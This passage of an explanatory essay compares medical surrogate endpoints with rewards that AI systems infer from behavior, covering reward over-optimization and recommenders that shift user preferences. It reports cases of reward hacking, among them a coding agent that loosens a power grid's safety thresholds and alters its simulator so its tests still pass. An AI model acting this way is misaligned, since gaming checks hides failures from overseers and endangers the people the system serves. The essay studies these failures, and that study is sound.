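Patients on the drugs were about 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or roughly one extra death for every 22 people treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Nonfatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so tracking those wouldn't have revealed the danger either.

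The researchers couldn't say how the drugs had caused the extra deaths. The drugs may sometimes have turned harmless premature beats into a lethal rhythm, which Maloney lists among the known risks of such drugs. The moricizine part of the trial continued until 1991, when the researchers stopped it because too many patients were dying in their first two weeks on the drug. For the longer phase, the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

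Maloney also points out that beta blockers, an older type of heart drug, helped such patients live longer, though apparently not by suppressing premature beats. A doctor who judged treatments only by premature beats could have preferred encainide to beta blockers.

The trial doesn't show that these drugs are always harmful. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the result to forms of heart disease that the trial hadn't covered. Bad results, like good ones, don't automatically apply to other groups of patients.

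### How a good predictor can mislead

Premature beats aren't the only surrogate to have failed. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* describes hormone therapy that improved women's cholesterol levels but caused more heart attacks, and fluoride treatment that made bones denser but led to more fractures. In 1996, the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described four ways this can happen. The table illustrates each with a heart drug and with Mara's app, where the surrogate is how much she watches:

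| How the surrogate fails | Heart drugs | Mara's app |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't a cause of the outcome | Premature beats may only be a sign of damaged muscle | She watches more when she has a free evening, and it is the free time she values |
| The treatment changes only one of several causes | A drug suppresses premature beats but leaves the arteries blocked | Better recommendations improve the videos but don't make her less lonely |
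| It misses how the treatment works | Beta blockers save lives without acting through premature beats | A bedtime reminder improves her mornings but not her viewing figures |
| The treatment has separate effects | A drug suppresses premature beats but triggers a lethal rhythm | Autoplay adds viewing but removes the pause in which she might decide to stop |

Autoplay can also produce what statisticians call the surrogate paradox. A treatment raises the surrogate, and people with more of the surrogate do better, yet the treatment makes people worse off. Suppose autoplay raises viewing by 2 units, and each unit of viewing goes with 1 more unit of value. Autoplay also costs users 3 units directly, perhaps by wearing down their sense of control. The total change in value is:

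2 × 1 − 3 = −1

Viewing has gone up and value has gone down, although people who watch more still get more out of the app.

The paradox can arise even if autoplay has no harmful effect apart from the viewing it adds. Suppose each extra unit of viewing has a value of 1 for nine out of ten users and −1 for the tenth, who has trouble stopping. Autoplay adds 2 units of viewing for the tenth user and none for the others, who stop when they have had enough. Average viewing rises by 0.2, but average value falls by 0.2 because all the added viewing is by the user it harms.

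### Testing whether a surrogate carries the whole effect

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement counts as a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. To check this in practice, researchers usually ask whether four conditions hold:

- The treatment affects the surrogate.
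- The treatment affects the true outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- The surrogate carries the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome.

If T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, the last condition is:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The test requires that, once you know how much someone watches, knowing whether they have autoplay gives you no more information about how well off they are. Autoplay fails this test in the example where it harms people directly, because among people who watch the same amount, those with autoplay are 3 units worse off.

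Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's criteria are not straightforward to verify. Someone who watches ten videos without autoplay probably likes videos more than someone who needs autoplay to reach ten, so comparing the two isn't fair, even if the researcher assigned autoplay at random. A small trial can also miss a real direct effect.

Freedman and colleagues suggested in 1992 that researchers instead estimate the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. This is one minus the ratio of the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate to the total effect. For autoplay, the remaining effect is −3 and the total effect is −1, so the proportion explained by viewing is 1 − (−3)/(−1) = −2. A negative value is hard to interpret as a proportion.

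### Association across people and across treatments

*Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) proposed replacing this proportion with two quantities. The first, the individual-level association, measures how closely the surrogate and the true outcome are related among patients who received the same treatment. The second compares the treatment's effect on the true outcome with its effect on the surrogate.

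A single trial gives only one such pair of effects. A researcher who uses it to predict what another treatment will do has to assume that the relationship will stay the same, which one trial can't test. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) therefore extended the method to several trials and measured the trial-level association, which is how well treatments' effects on the surrogate predict their effects on the true outcome.

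The two associations can be completely different. Suppose a platform tests four features in separate randomized experiments. In every experiment, each extra unit of viewing goes with exactly 1 more unit of value across users, so the individual-level association is perfect. But the features also have direct effects:

| Feature | Effect on viewing | Direct effect on value | Total effect on value |
|---|---|---|---|
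| Autoplay | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Better search | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Notifications | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Subtitles | +2 | +1 | +3 |

Across the four experiments, the correlation between a feature's effect on viewing and its total effect on value is zero. If a fifth feature raised viewing by 2, the platform couldn't predict whether its effect on value would be like that of autoplay or subtitles. For this reason, Buyse says in *Validation of surrogate endpoints using meta-analyses of individual patient data* that a good surrogate should predict a treatment's effect on the true outcome, not merely correlate with that outcome.

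When the trial-level association is strong, researchers can calculate how large an effect on the surrogate must be for them to expect any benefit. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (Wheaton and Bujkiewicz, 2025) describes a cancer drug for which the threshold was a 23% reduction in the rate of recurrence or death. The drug reduced that rate by 43%, which supported the prediction that patients would live longer.

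Such a prediction still assumes that the new treatment resembles the ones in the earlier trials, and recent cancer data show how much this matters. Rahimzadeh, Li and colleagues, in *Efficacy and Safety Evidence Supporting Cancer Drug Approvals in Switzerland (2001–2020)*, pooled trials of approved drugs, most of which had used a surrogate as the main outcome. In trials of solid tumors where treatment wasn't expected to cure the patient, the effects differed by type of drug:

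| Type of drug | Reduction in the rate of progression or death | Reduction in the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted drugs, which act on particular molecules in a cancer | 52% | 26% |
| Checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack a cancer | 28% | 29% |

Suppose a researcher had learned from targeted drugs how a delay in progression translates into survival, then applied the same ratio (on the logarithmic scale researchers use for such rates) to checkpoint inhibitors. The researcher would have expected checkpoint inhibitors to reduce the death rate by about 13%, less than half the actual reduction, so the surrogate would have made a useful type of drug look worse than it was.

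Not all of these gaps reflect failures of the surrogate. Patients in a comparison group often switch to the new drug once their cancer progresses, which can hide its effect on survival. The analysis also covers only approved drugs, so it leaves out treatments that improved a surrogate and then failed.

### How often do regulators rely on validated surrogates?

US law sets different standards for surrogates depending on the kind of approval to sell a drug, as the Food and Drug Administration's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* explains. A surrogate that is "known" to predict benefit can support traditional approval. One that is only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support accelerated approval, after which the manufacturer has to run another trial to confirm the benefit.

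The FDA's table lists more than 200 surrogates, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* criticizes the table for not showing how strong the evidence is for any of them. *Study*, a news article by Craven (2024), reports that Joshua Wallach and colleagues examined the evidence for 37 surrogates listed for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22, they found no published analysis that pooled several trials to compare effects on the surrogate with effects on an outcome that matters to patients. For the rest, they found 59 surrogate-outcome pairs with a reported measure of how well the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on the outcome, and only ten pairs had strong evidence. The FDA may have unpublished data supporting some of the others.

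The evidence on cancer is also uneven. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) reviewed 12 surrogates for survival in colorectal cancer. Only disease-free survival (the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies) consistently had good evidence, and that was in patients whose cancer hadn't spread to distant organs. Treatment effects on disease-free survival accounted for a median of 92% of the variation in treatment effects on survival. For cancer that had spread, the median was 55% for progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) and 33% for response rate (the share of patients whose tumors shrink substantially).

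Response rate is nevertheless becoming more common. A study of 385 US approvals of cancer drugs for adults found that response rate was the main measure in 10% of approvals in 2006–2010 and 42.6% in 2021–2025. The share that used overall survival fell from 40% to 18.7% (reported in Al-Faruque, 2026, *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*).

Wheaton and Bujkiewicz examined 47 appraisals of cancer drugs in England and Wales from 2022 and 2023, of which 18 used surrogates. The appraisals discussed 37 surrogates. Manufacturers supported 11 with randomized trials, 7 with observational studies and 12 with clinical opinion, and gave no evidence for the other 7. Only two cases included the size of the effect on the final outcome that the surrogate predicted.

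Requiring a confirmatory trial doesn't always solve the problem, because that trial may use a surrogate too. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* describes a 2025 study of 50 accelerated approvals for conditions other than cancer. The FDA had converted 19 of them to regular approvals, 10 based on surrogates. Seven of the 19 conversions relied on the same endpoint as the original approval.

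The FDA is more careful with some surrogates. It accepts bone density as the main measure of an osteoporosis drug in men, but only after the drug has been shown to prevent spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. Fluoride couldn't have passed that test just by making bones denser. The table also lists blood pressure as acceptable for drugs with any mechanism, but lists many other surrogates only for particular types of drug.

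### What an inferred reward would need

Most evidence for inferred rewards is about people or choices, and little is about treatments. A survey might show that people with a higher inferred reward for reading say they value reading more, which is an individual-level association. Tests under changed circumstances come closer to trial-level evidence, but they would also have to show how each change affects value.

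A program that acts on an inferred reward is a treatment in this sense. To justify trusting the inferred reward, researchers would need many randomized experiments, each testing a different change to what the program does. They would measure how much each change raised the inferred reward and how much it improved an outcome agreed on beforehand. If larger increases in the inferred reward came with larger improvements in the outcome, a rise in the inferred reward would be a good reason to expect the next change to improve the outcome too.

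A platform with a billion users that has tested only three features has only three data points about how effects on viewing translate into effects on value. Social media companies could collect many more, because they already run experiments constantly and could ask a sample of users in each one about their experience. The trial of five alternative feeds around the 2024 US election measured both time spent and users' reported experiences, but five feeds are too few to estimate that relationship reliably.

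Even a strong association would apply mainly to changes like those already tested. An association based on changes to a video feed wouldn't justify much confidence in a program that manages Mara's money or chooses her job, just as results for targeted drugs were a poor guide to checkpoint inhibitors.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A program that maximizes an inferred reward searches for ways to raise its score, whereas a drug doesn't search for ways to raise the surrogate. Encainide acted on the heart in the same way whatever the researchers measured. The program compares many possible actions and picks the one with the highest score, which may be high only because the reward is wrong about that action. An association based on features that engineers chose for ordinary reasons might not hold for actions the program picks this way. A drug also stays the same after approval,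 but a developer can retrain a program every month, and someone then has to decide whether the old trials still apply.

The other important difference is that medicine can eventually count deaths, but there is no agreed final measure of whether someone got what they valued. Medicine has part of the same problem, though, because counting deaths doesn't show whether a patient was right to take a drug. In Rahimzadeh and colleagues' data, the new drugs added about 2.4 months to median survival and raised the risk of serious adverse events by 26%. Whether such a drug is worth taking depends on what the patient wants from those months.

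One reply is that people's judgments much later could serve as a partial endpoint. Researchers could randomly assign people like Mara either to use a program that plans their evenings or to carry on as before. A year later, they could ask both groups how the year had gone and whether they would spend their evenings the same way again. By then, Mara would have lived with the lost sleep, the unread books and whatever she had enjoyed. Her answer wouldn't depend on what she felt like doing at nine o'clock on one evening, and the comparison group would show how people judge a year without the program.

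These judgments would also contain errors. People misremember how experiences felt, as when Kahneman's participants chose to repeat the longer of two painful trials. They also get used to things, so someone who has stopped reading may not notice what they are missing. A program that Mara had used for a year could even have changed the standards by which she judges it.

Bad results would therefore be more informative than good ones. If people with the program regretted their year much more often than people without it, that would be strong evidence against the inferred reward or the way the program used it. If both groups were equally content, the program might have served its users' values, or its users might have adjusted to a life they wouldn't have chosen. Asking people to rate how they feel during the year could reveal some cases of such adjustment, and researchers could require that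 the program worsen neither these ratings nor people's regret about the year.

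## Why can a reward that fits behavior fail when it is optimized?

If people came to regret a year with such a program, the inferred reward might have been wrong about most of their evenings, or right about nearly all of them and wrong about a few that the program kept bringing about. The second case could arise even if Mara had no habits or false beliefs, and so no biases to separate from her values. Suppose she follows the Boltzmann formula exactly, and a researcher knows this and can watch her for as long as necessary.

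### What rational behavior leaves open

Even perfectly rational behavior fits many rewards, including a reward of zero for everything. Rawat and Rust explain that Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. But the behavior doesn't show that the true reward has the widest margin. Optimal behavior can't reveal the scale of the rewards either, since doubling all of them leaves the best policy unchanged.

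A less obvious ambiguity is potential shaping, which moves reward from one moment to another. Attach any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each situation s. If action a leads from s to s′, the new reward is:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount rate, the weight given to a reward that arrives one step later. Entering a situation adds its discounted potential, and leaving it one step later subtracts the same amount after discounting, so the two cancel. If the task never ends, adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which every situation has the same potential.

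Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that Boltzmann behavior with a known β leaves exactly two ambiguities in the reward that more data can't remove: potential shaping and what they call S′-redistribution. The second matters when an action has uncertain results.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, illustrate shaping with three situations, which here could be Mara's sofa, her video app and her bed. From the sofa she can go straight to bed, or she can tap the app, watch for a while and then go to bed. Let γ be 0.9, and give the app a potential of 10 and the other two situations a potential of 0:

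| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the app | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |
| Watch, then go to bed | 5 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| Go straight to bed | 2 | 2 |
| Total for tapping and watching | −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 | 8 − 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 |

With β at 1, both rewards predict that Mara taps the app on 82% of evenings. A researcher who inferred the shaped reward would think she loves tapping and hates watching, but still forecast her evenings accurately. A program that used this reward to plan her evenings would also choose correctly, because 3.5 is more than 2 in both columns. Skalse and colleagues show that for most kinds of data, the remaining ambiguity is harmless in this way if the program works in the environment where the researcher collected the data.

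### When circumstances change

Now suppose Mara installs a blocker, so that tapping the app does nothing and she goes to bed. A tap is now worth −1 under the true reward, so she should skip it. But it is still worth 8 under the shaped reward, so a program optimizing that reward would have her tap the blocked app every night. The shaped reward still adds 9 points for the tap but no longer subtracts the 10 points that used to cancel them.

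This happens because the table assigns each reward to an action, regardless of what the action leads to. If the reward can also depend on the result, the extra 9 points are given for reaching the videos, so a blocked tap doesn't earn them. Potential shaping is then harmless in every environment with the same discount rate.

But when rewards depend on an action's result, S′-redistribution can change the reward for each result while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose a tap leads to a good video half the time and a dull one half the time. Rewards of 2 for a good video and 0 for a dull one average 1, and so do rewards of −98 for a good video and 100 for a dull one. Mara has to choose before she knows which video she will get, so her choices reflect only the average. If the app improves and 90% of its videos are good, a tap is worth 1.8 by the first pair of rewards and −78.2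 by the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the chances of an action's results change, the inferred reward for that action could have any average. People can rule out the second pair here only because they already know that good videos are better than dull ones.

Rawat and Rust describe two conditions under which behavior would identify the reward. One is that the researcher already knows the reward of one action in every situation. With 100 situations and five actions in each, there are 500 rewards to find but only 400 independent probabilities, because the probabilities of choosing the five actions in a situation add up to 1. The known rewards supply the missing 100. In a 2026 study of people reading serialized fiction, for instance, the researchers set the reward for giving up on a story at zero. A wrong value would have fitted the readers' behavior just as well, and Rawat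 and Rust warn that predictions for new circumstances could then be wrong.

The other condition is that the researcher sees the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. A 2021 proof shows that this can identify rewards up to a constant. With the blocker as the second environment, Mara should tap the blocked app on about 5% of evenings under the true reward and on more than 99% under the shaped reward, so a week of watching her would probably be enough to tell the two rewards apart. This still assumes that she is rational and wants the same things in both environments.

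### Why a small average error isn't enough

Real data are also finite, so an inferred reward will contain errors that more data could have removed. Suppose 9,999 of every 10,000 evenings in Mara's record are ordinary ones worth 0 to her, and the inferred reward scores them correctly. On the remaining evening, she fell asleep with autoplay on, the videos ran until dawn, and she missed an important meeting. That evening was worth −99 to her, but the inferred reward gives it 1 because she seemed to watch so much. This error of 100 adds only 0.01 to the average error over the record.

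A test on a few hundred held-out evenings would almost certainly miss this. A program that can cause such an evening will do so every night, because 1 is more than 0, and Mara will lose 99 each time. The average error was small because the bad evening was rare, but the program makes it common.

Low error protects Mara in some cases. If the inferred reward is within ε of the true one for every possible evening, the program can overrate its own choice by at most ε and underrate the best choice by at most ε, so its regret is at most 2ε per evening. If only the average error over the record is ε, a bound also requires that neither the program's policy nor the best policy produces any kind of evening more than C times as often as it occurs in the record. Regret is then at most 2Cε. In the example C is 10,000, so the bound is 200, which is too large to be useful.

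A proxy that correlates highly with the true reward can also fail when it is optimized. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example from traffic, where average speed correlates closely with commute times as long as people drive normally. A policy that maximized average speed did worse on the true reward than typical human driving. The policy drove differently from the normal driving that the correlation described. Medicine's surrogate paradox is similar.

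Skalse and Abate point out that the usual way of measuring the distance between two rewards can mislead. If any reward is multiplied by 0.001, the result is numerically close to its own negative, but the two rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. Their preferred measure first removes the effects of shaping, redistribution and scale. It is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 when the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 when the rewards are unrelated. A small distance on this measure limits regret, but computing it requires the true reward, and it applies to only one environment and one discount rate.

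### Small errors in the assumed model

So far the researcher has known exactly how Mara chooses. Skalse and Abate find that when the assumed model is slightly wrong, the effect depends on which part is wrong. A wrong β doesn't change the ranking of policies, because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward.

A wrong discount rate can be much worse. Suppose Mara's true rewards are those in the table but her discount rate is 0.93. Tapping and watching are then worth −1 + 0.93 × 5 = 3.65 to her. A researcher who assumes a rate of 0.9 could infer a reward of 93.65 for tapping and −100 for watching, which fits her behavior perfectly because 93.65 − 0.9 × 100 is also 3.65. But at her real discount rate, the inferred total is 93.65 − 93 = 0.65, which is less than the 2 for going straight to bed. A program that used this reward with the correct rate would send her to bed on evenings when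 she would rather watch.

A much smaller error in the discount rate could also have reversed the recommendation, because the mismatch needed shrinks as the rewards that cancel each other grow. Skalse and Abate prove that under any mismatch, however slight, the standard models can return a reward at least 0.5 away from the true one. Correcting the rate later doesn't guarantee a closer reward, because the result holds whichever discount rate is used to compare the two rewards.

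The same is true of small mistakes about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate imagine someone moving around a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to end straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward could give 1 for each result. Another could give −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Nobody could tell the two rewards apart from behavior on the slippery floor. On a dry floor every step goes straight, so the first reward favors going right and the second favors going left.

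They also prove that tiny changes in the observed behavior can reverse the inferred reward. If Mara scrolls on 49% of evenings instead of 51%, the program infers that she slightly prefers reading to scrolling, rather than the reverse. But a mistake about such a slight preference does her little harm, at least while her circumstances stay the same.

All of these worst-case results show that a reward far from the truth could fit the behavior, not that a sensible method would choose it. Few methods would assign Mara a reward of 93.65 for tapping a screen, and a rule against such extreme values would exclude that answer. Skalse and Abate suggest restrictions of this kind, but warn that the true reward has to satisfy them too. In the delivery-van experiments, even an inaccurate model of choice led to near-optimal driving once there was enough data.

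### What happens when companies optimize learned rewards

Training on human feedback optimizes a chatbot to give answers that a learned reward model scores highly. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues tested the effect of this optimization, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences, then optimized answers to score highly on the proxies while tracking the gold score. As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell.

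They measured optimization by the KL divergence, K, which is how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the original model's. The gold score at first grew roughly with the square root of K. One simple way to optimize is to generate N answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a K of about ln N − (N − 1)/N. K is 0.6 for the best of four answers and about 8 for the best of 8,192.

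Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of data. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons supplied by a much larger gold model, and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. In a simplified model where the rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they prove that the average improvement can't exceed:

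σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that comparisons give information only about the answers they include, and the best of those answers improves very slowly as more are added, just as the tallest person in a crowd of a million isn't much taller than the tallest in a crowd of a thousand. Once K passes the logarithm of the amount of data, further optimization brings no more gain and may start to select for the proxy's errors.

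The measured peaks followed this pattern closely. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M alone explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the conclusion that returns diminish steeply. The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change about a third of the preferences. But their gold standard was another model, and they list a test with human preferences as future work.

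Optimizing a proxy reward doesn't always end with a lower true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes theoretical work from 2025 in which the true reward can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A proxy that is wrong by the same constant for every answer does no harm. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the answers that optimization finds.

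In other cases, optimization raises the proxy reward without improving the true reward. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that deliberately rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Someone who saw only the proxy reward would have thought training was going well. Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't solve the problem either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that these methods get worse in a similar way when the trained model moves too far from the original.

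### Four remedies

One remedy is to collect data on a wider range of situations, which lowers C in the bound 2Cε. If the data cover everything the program might do, about as often as the program does it, a small average error is enough to keep the bound small. But it is hard to know which situations to cover. A researcher would need about a million evenings of data to see a one-in-10,000 evening a hundred times by chance. Asking Mara directly about autoplay running until dawn would take far less effort, but the researcher would need to think of that possibility first.

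Researchers can also collect new feedback while the program is optimizing. They would then see the evenings the program produces, and one bad night would be enough to correct the reward for autoplay. This works if people can recognize the mistake and the damage is reversible, but it guarantees nothing about the next mistake. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that runs software for an energy grid and loses reward for outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes its tests. A designer can fix any one loophole after finding it, but there may be far too many to find in advance.

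Companies commonly penalize departures from familiar behavior by subtracting a multiple of K from the reward. This limits how far optimization goes, but it controls the average change in behavior, not the change in how often each kind of evening occurs. Even with K limited to 0.1, the program could raise the frequency of all-night autoplay from one evening in 10,000 to about one in 45, and Mara would lose an average of 2.2 per evening. A strict cap on how much more often each kind of evening may occur would give a firmer guarantee. Both the penalty and the cap assume that familiar behavior is acceptable. If Mara scrolls out of habit, a program that stays close to her usual evenings will preserve her scrolling whether she values it or not.

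The last remedy is to estimate the uncertainty in the reward and be cautious where it is highest. For example, a researcher can train several reward models and have the program use the lowest of their scores. If the true reward is never below that score, the program will do at least as well as the score indicates. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which such methods reduce over-optimization, and one proof that a cautious estimate can succeed where the ordinary one fails if the data cover the relevant situations. But models trained on the same record share its gaps. If the record includes no evening when someone watched all night, all the models may give higher scores to more viewing.

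### How much evidence does a more powerful program need?

The answer depends on what counts as failure, and regret is a poor measure of it because it doesn't show whether a program left someone better or worse off. If the best possible program would give Mara evenings worth 10 and her program gives her evenings worth 7, the regret is 3 whether her evenings were worth 4 or 9 before. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose two other reference points. The first is the value she would get with no program, and anything below it is harmful. The second is the value of a future unrelated to her preferences, which is usually much lower because people have spent so long arranging the world to suit themselves. The closer a program brings her to the second, the more catastrophic its performance.

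*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which uses a similar definition, shows that avoiding such an outcome requires at least D/α bits of information about the true reward. This bound applies to a program that has an accurate model of its environment and fully maximizes a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. D measures how much better the result must be than an arbitrary outcome. The attainability, α, is the highest chance that any particular outcome will be within the program's reach. If a program has a huge range of possible outcomes, its reward must be right about a huge number of them, because nobody knows in advance which ones the program will be able to bring about.

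Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, an acceptable result is worth 0.5, and optimizing an arbitrary reward would give about 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If each outcome has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits about what people value. A choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so getting that much information from choices would take at least 2.3 million comparisons. If the chance is at most one in a billion, it would take at least 2.3 billion comparisons.

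The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Someone who learns that Mara hates losing sleep has learned something about every future in which she loses sleep. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to outcomes that fall into groups with the same value, and argue that the number of groups that matter could still be enormous. But if a few known features determined what Mara values, a few hundred comparisons might be enough, as they were for the delivery van. The bound is therefore a serious warning about programs that can produce outcomes unlike any that people have judged, but it matters much less for familiar choices.

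Aouad and colleagues' result supports the same conclusion without assuming an all-powerful optimizer. In their model, supporting each additional unit of K takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. The improvement grows only with the square root of K, so doubling the improvement requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

Weaker optimization needs much less information about the true reward. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a tiny amount can make a program better than no program, if the program stays close enough to harmless default behavior. But it will also miss most of what a stronger program could achieve. Restricting what the program can do also reduces the information needed. If it can only suggest a book or the video app, both of which are within reach every evening, α is 1 and the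 bound falls from millions of bits to two or three.

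## Can behavior shaped by an AI confirm that AI's picture of values?

Even a program that can only suggest a book or the video app may change how Mara chooses between them. If it infers that she prefers videos and suggests the app every evening, she may watch more, and her viewing will then seem to confirm the inference. Checking an inferred reward against someone's behavior is circular whenever a program has already acted on that reward and its actions have changed the person or their options. In the delivery-van experiments, training people to fit a model also changed their answers, but the researchers could still compare the results with the true reward because they had written it themselves.

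### How a wrong guess comes true

Suppose a recommender's model puts Mara's taste for cooking videos at 0.8, meaning that she would pick one 80% of the time if other videos were just as easy to find. Her true figure starts at 0.5. The recommender fills her feed with cooking videos, and each week the exposure moves her taste 30% of the remaining distance toward 0.8. After t weeks the model's error is 0.3 × 0.7ᵗ, which is less than 0.01 after ten weeks. A researcher who tested the model then would find it almost perfect, although its error was 0.3 at the start.

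A recommender that started with the opposite mistake would do equally well:

| Weeks of exposure | Mara's taste if the recommender assumes 0.8 | Mara's taste if it assumes 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

Updating the model doesn't solve the problem. If the recommender replaces 0.8 with the 0.59 it observes after the first week, its error falls to zero and Mara's taste stops moving. But her taste is still 0.09 away from where it started, and nothing in her later behavior would reveal that shift.

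The example treats everything behind Mara's choices as one number. In practice, the recommender might have changed her options, beliefs, habits or values, and each change affects the test differently:

| What changed | How it could happen | What happens to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The feed drops history documentaries, so she picks from what is left | It mistakes scarcity for preference until the documentaries return |
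| Beliefs | The feed shows her three dull documentaries, and she concludes that they are all dull | It mistakes a false belief for preference until she learns otherwise |
| Habits | She taps the first cooking video without thinking | It mistakes repetition for preference, perhaps long after the feed returns to normal |
| Values | She comes to love cooking | The inferred reward is now right, so her present behavior can't reveal the earlier error |

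Missing options are the easiest problem to deal with, because a researcher with a record of what the feed offered can compare each choice with its real alternatives. No such record exists of Mara's beliefs, habits and values. If her values have changed, the company may be right that she loves cooking videos, but it would be wrong to say it discovered this about her.

### Why stable predictions prove little

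A prediction is "performative" if it influences what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model stable if no other model would do better on the behavior that it produces. If θ stands for a model's settings, D(θ) for the behavior that results from using them, and ℓ for the prediction error, a stable model θ* satisfies:

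θ* = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ*)

A model is stable if retraining it on new data returns the same model. This definition doesn't include behavior from before anyone used the model, so stability is no evidence that the model was accurate at the start.

One of their examples, a biased coin, can also be applied to Mara. Suppose that she would pick cooking on 60% of evenings without a recommender, and that the recommender's suggestions raise this share by 3 points for every 10 points its prediction exceeds 50%. If it predicts 60%, she picks cooking on 63% of evenings. If it is then retrained to predict 63%, she picks cooking on 63.9%, and with repeated retraining both figures settle at about 64.3%. The prediction is then exactly right about what Mara picks with the recommender, but about 4.3 points too high for what she would pick without it.

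The model with the smallest average squared error isn't the stable one. It predicts 75%, which raises the true figure to 67.5%. Its prediction is too high, but it also makes Mara's choices less varied and so easier to predict, which lowers the average squared error by more than the overestimate adds. A company that judged models only by their accuracy in use would therefore have a reason to shift her choices further.

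Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the error measure is well behaved and small changes in the model have small enough effects on behavior. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to any learning method whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Because so many methods reach stability, reaching it is weak evidence of what people valued beforehand. A stable model may not even predict well. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where methods that look for stable points arrive at the model with the largest error in use.

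Testing the predictions more thoroughly won't necessarily help. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build predictors that shape people's behavior and whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the real outcomes. In *Performative Prediction*, a review that shares its title with the earlier paper, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish between predicting well by learning about people and predicting well by steering them. They also discuss performative power, a measure of how far a platform can steer its users. This measure is more useful here than accuracy alone, which can't show whether good predictions come from learning or steering.

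This framework assumes that a model produces the same behavior every time a company uses it. If Mara formed a lasting habit or a new value, the assumption would fail, because she would respond differently to the same feed the second time.

### Making people easier to satisfy

A recommender that plans ahead may have an incentive to change people's preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* with simulated users, whose preferences drifted toward ones they expected to be easy to satisfy. Users chose more consistently when they had certain preferences, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting them toward those preferences.

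Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender three times, by the preferences users had at each moment, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations:

| Recommender | Preferences at each moment | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
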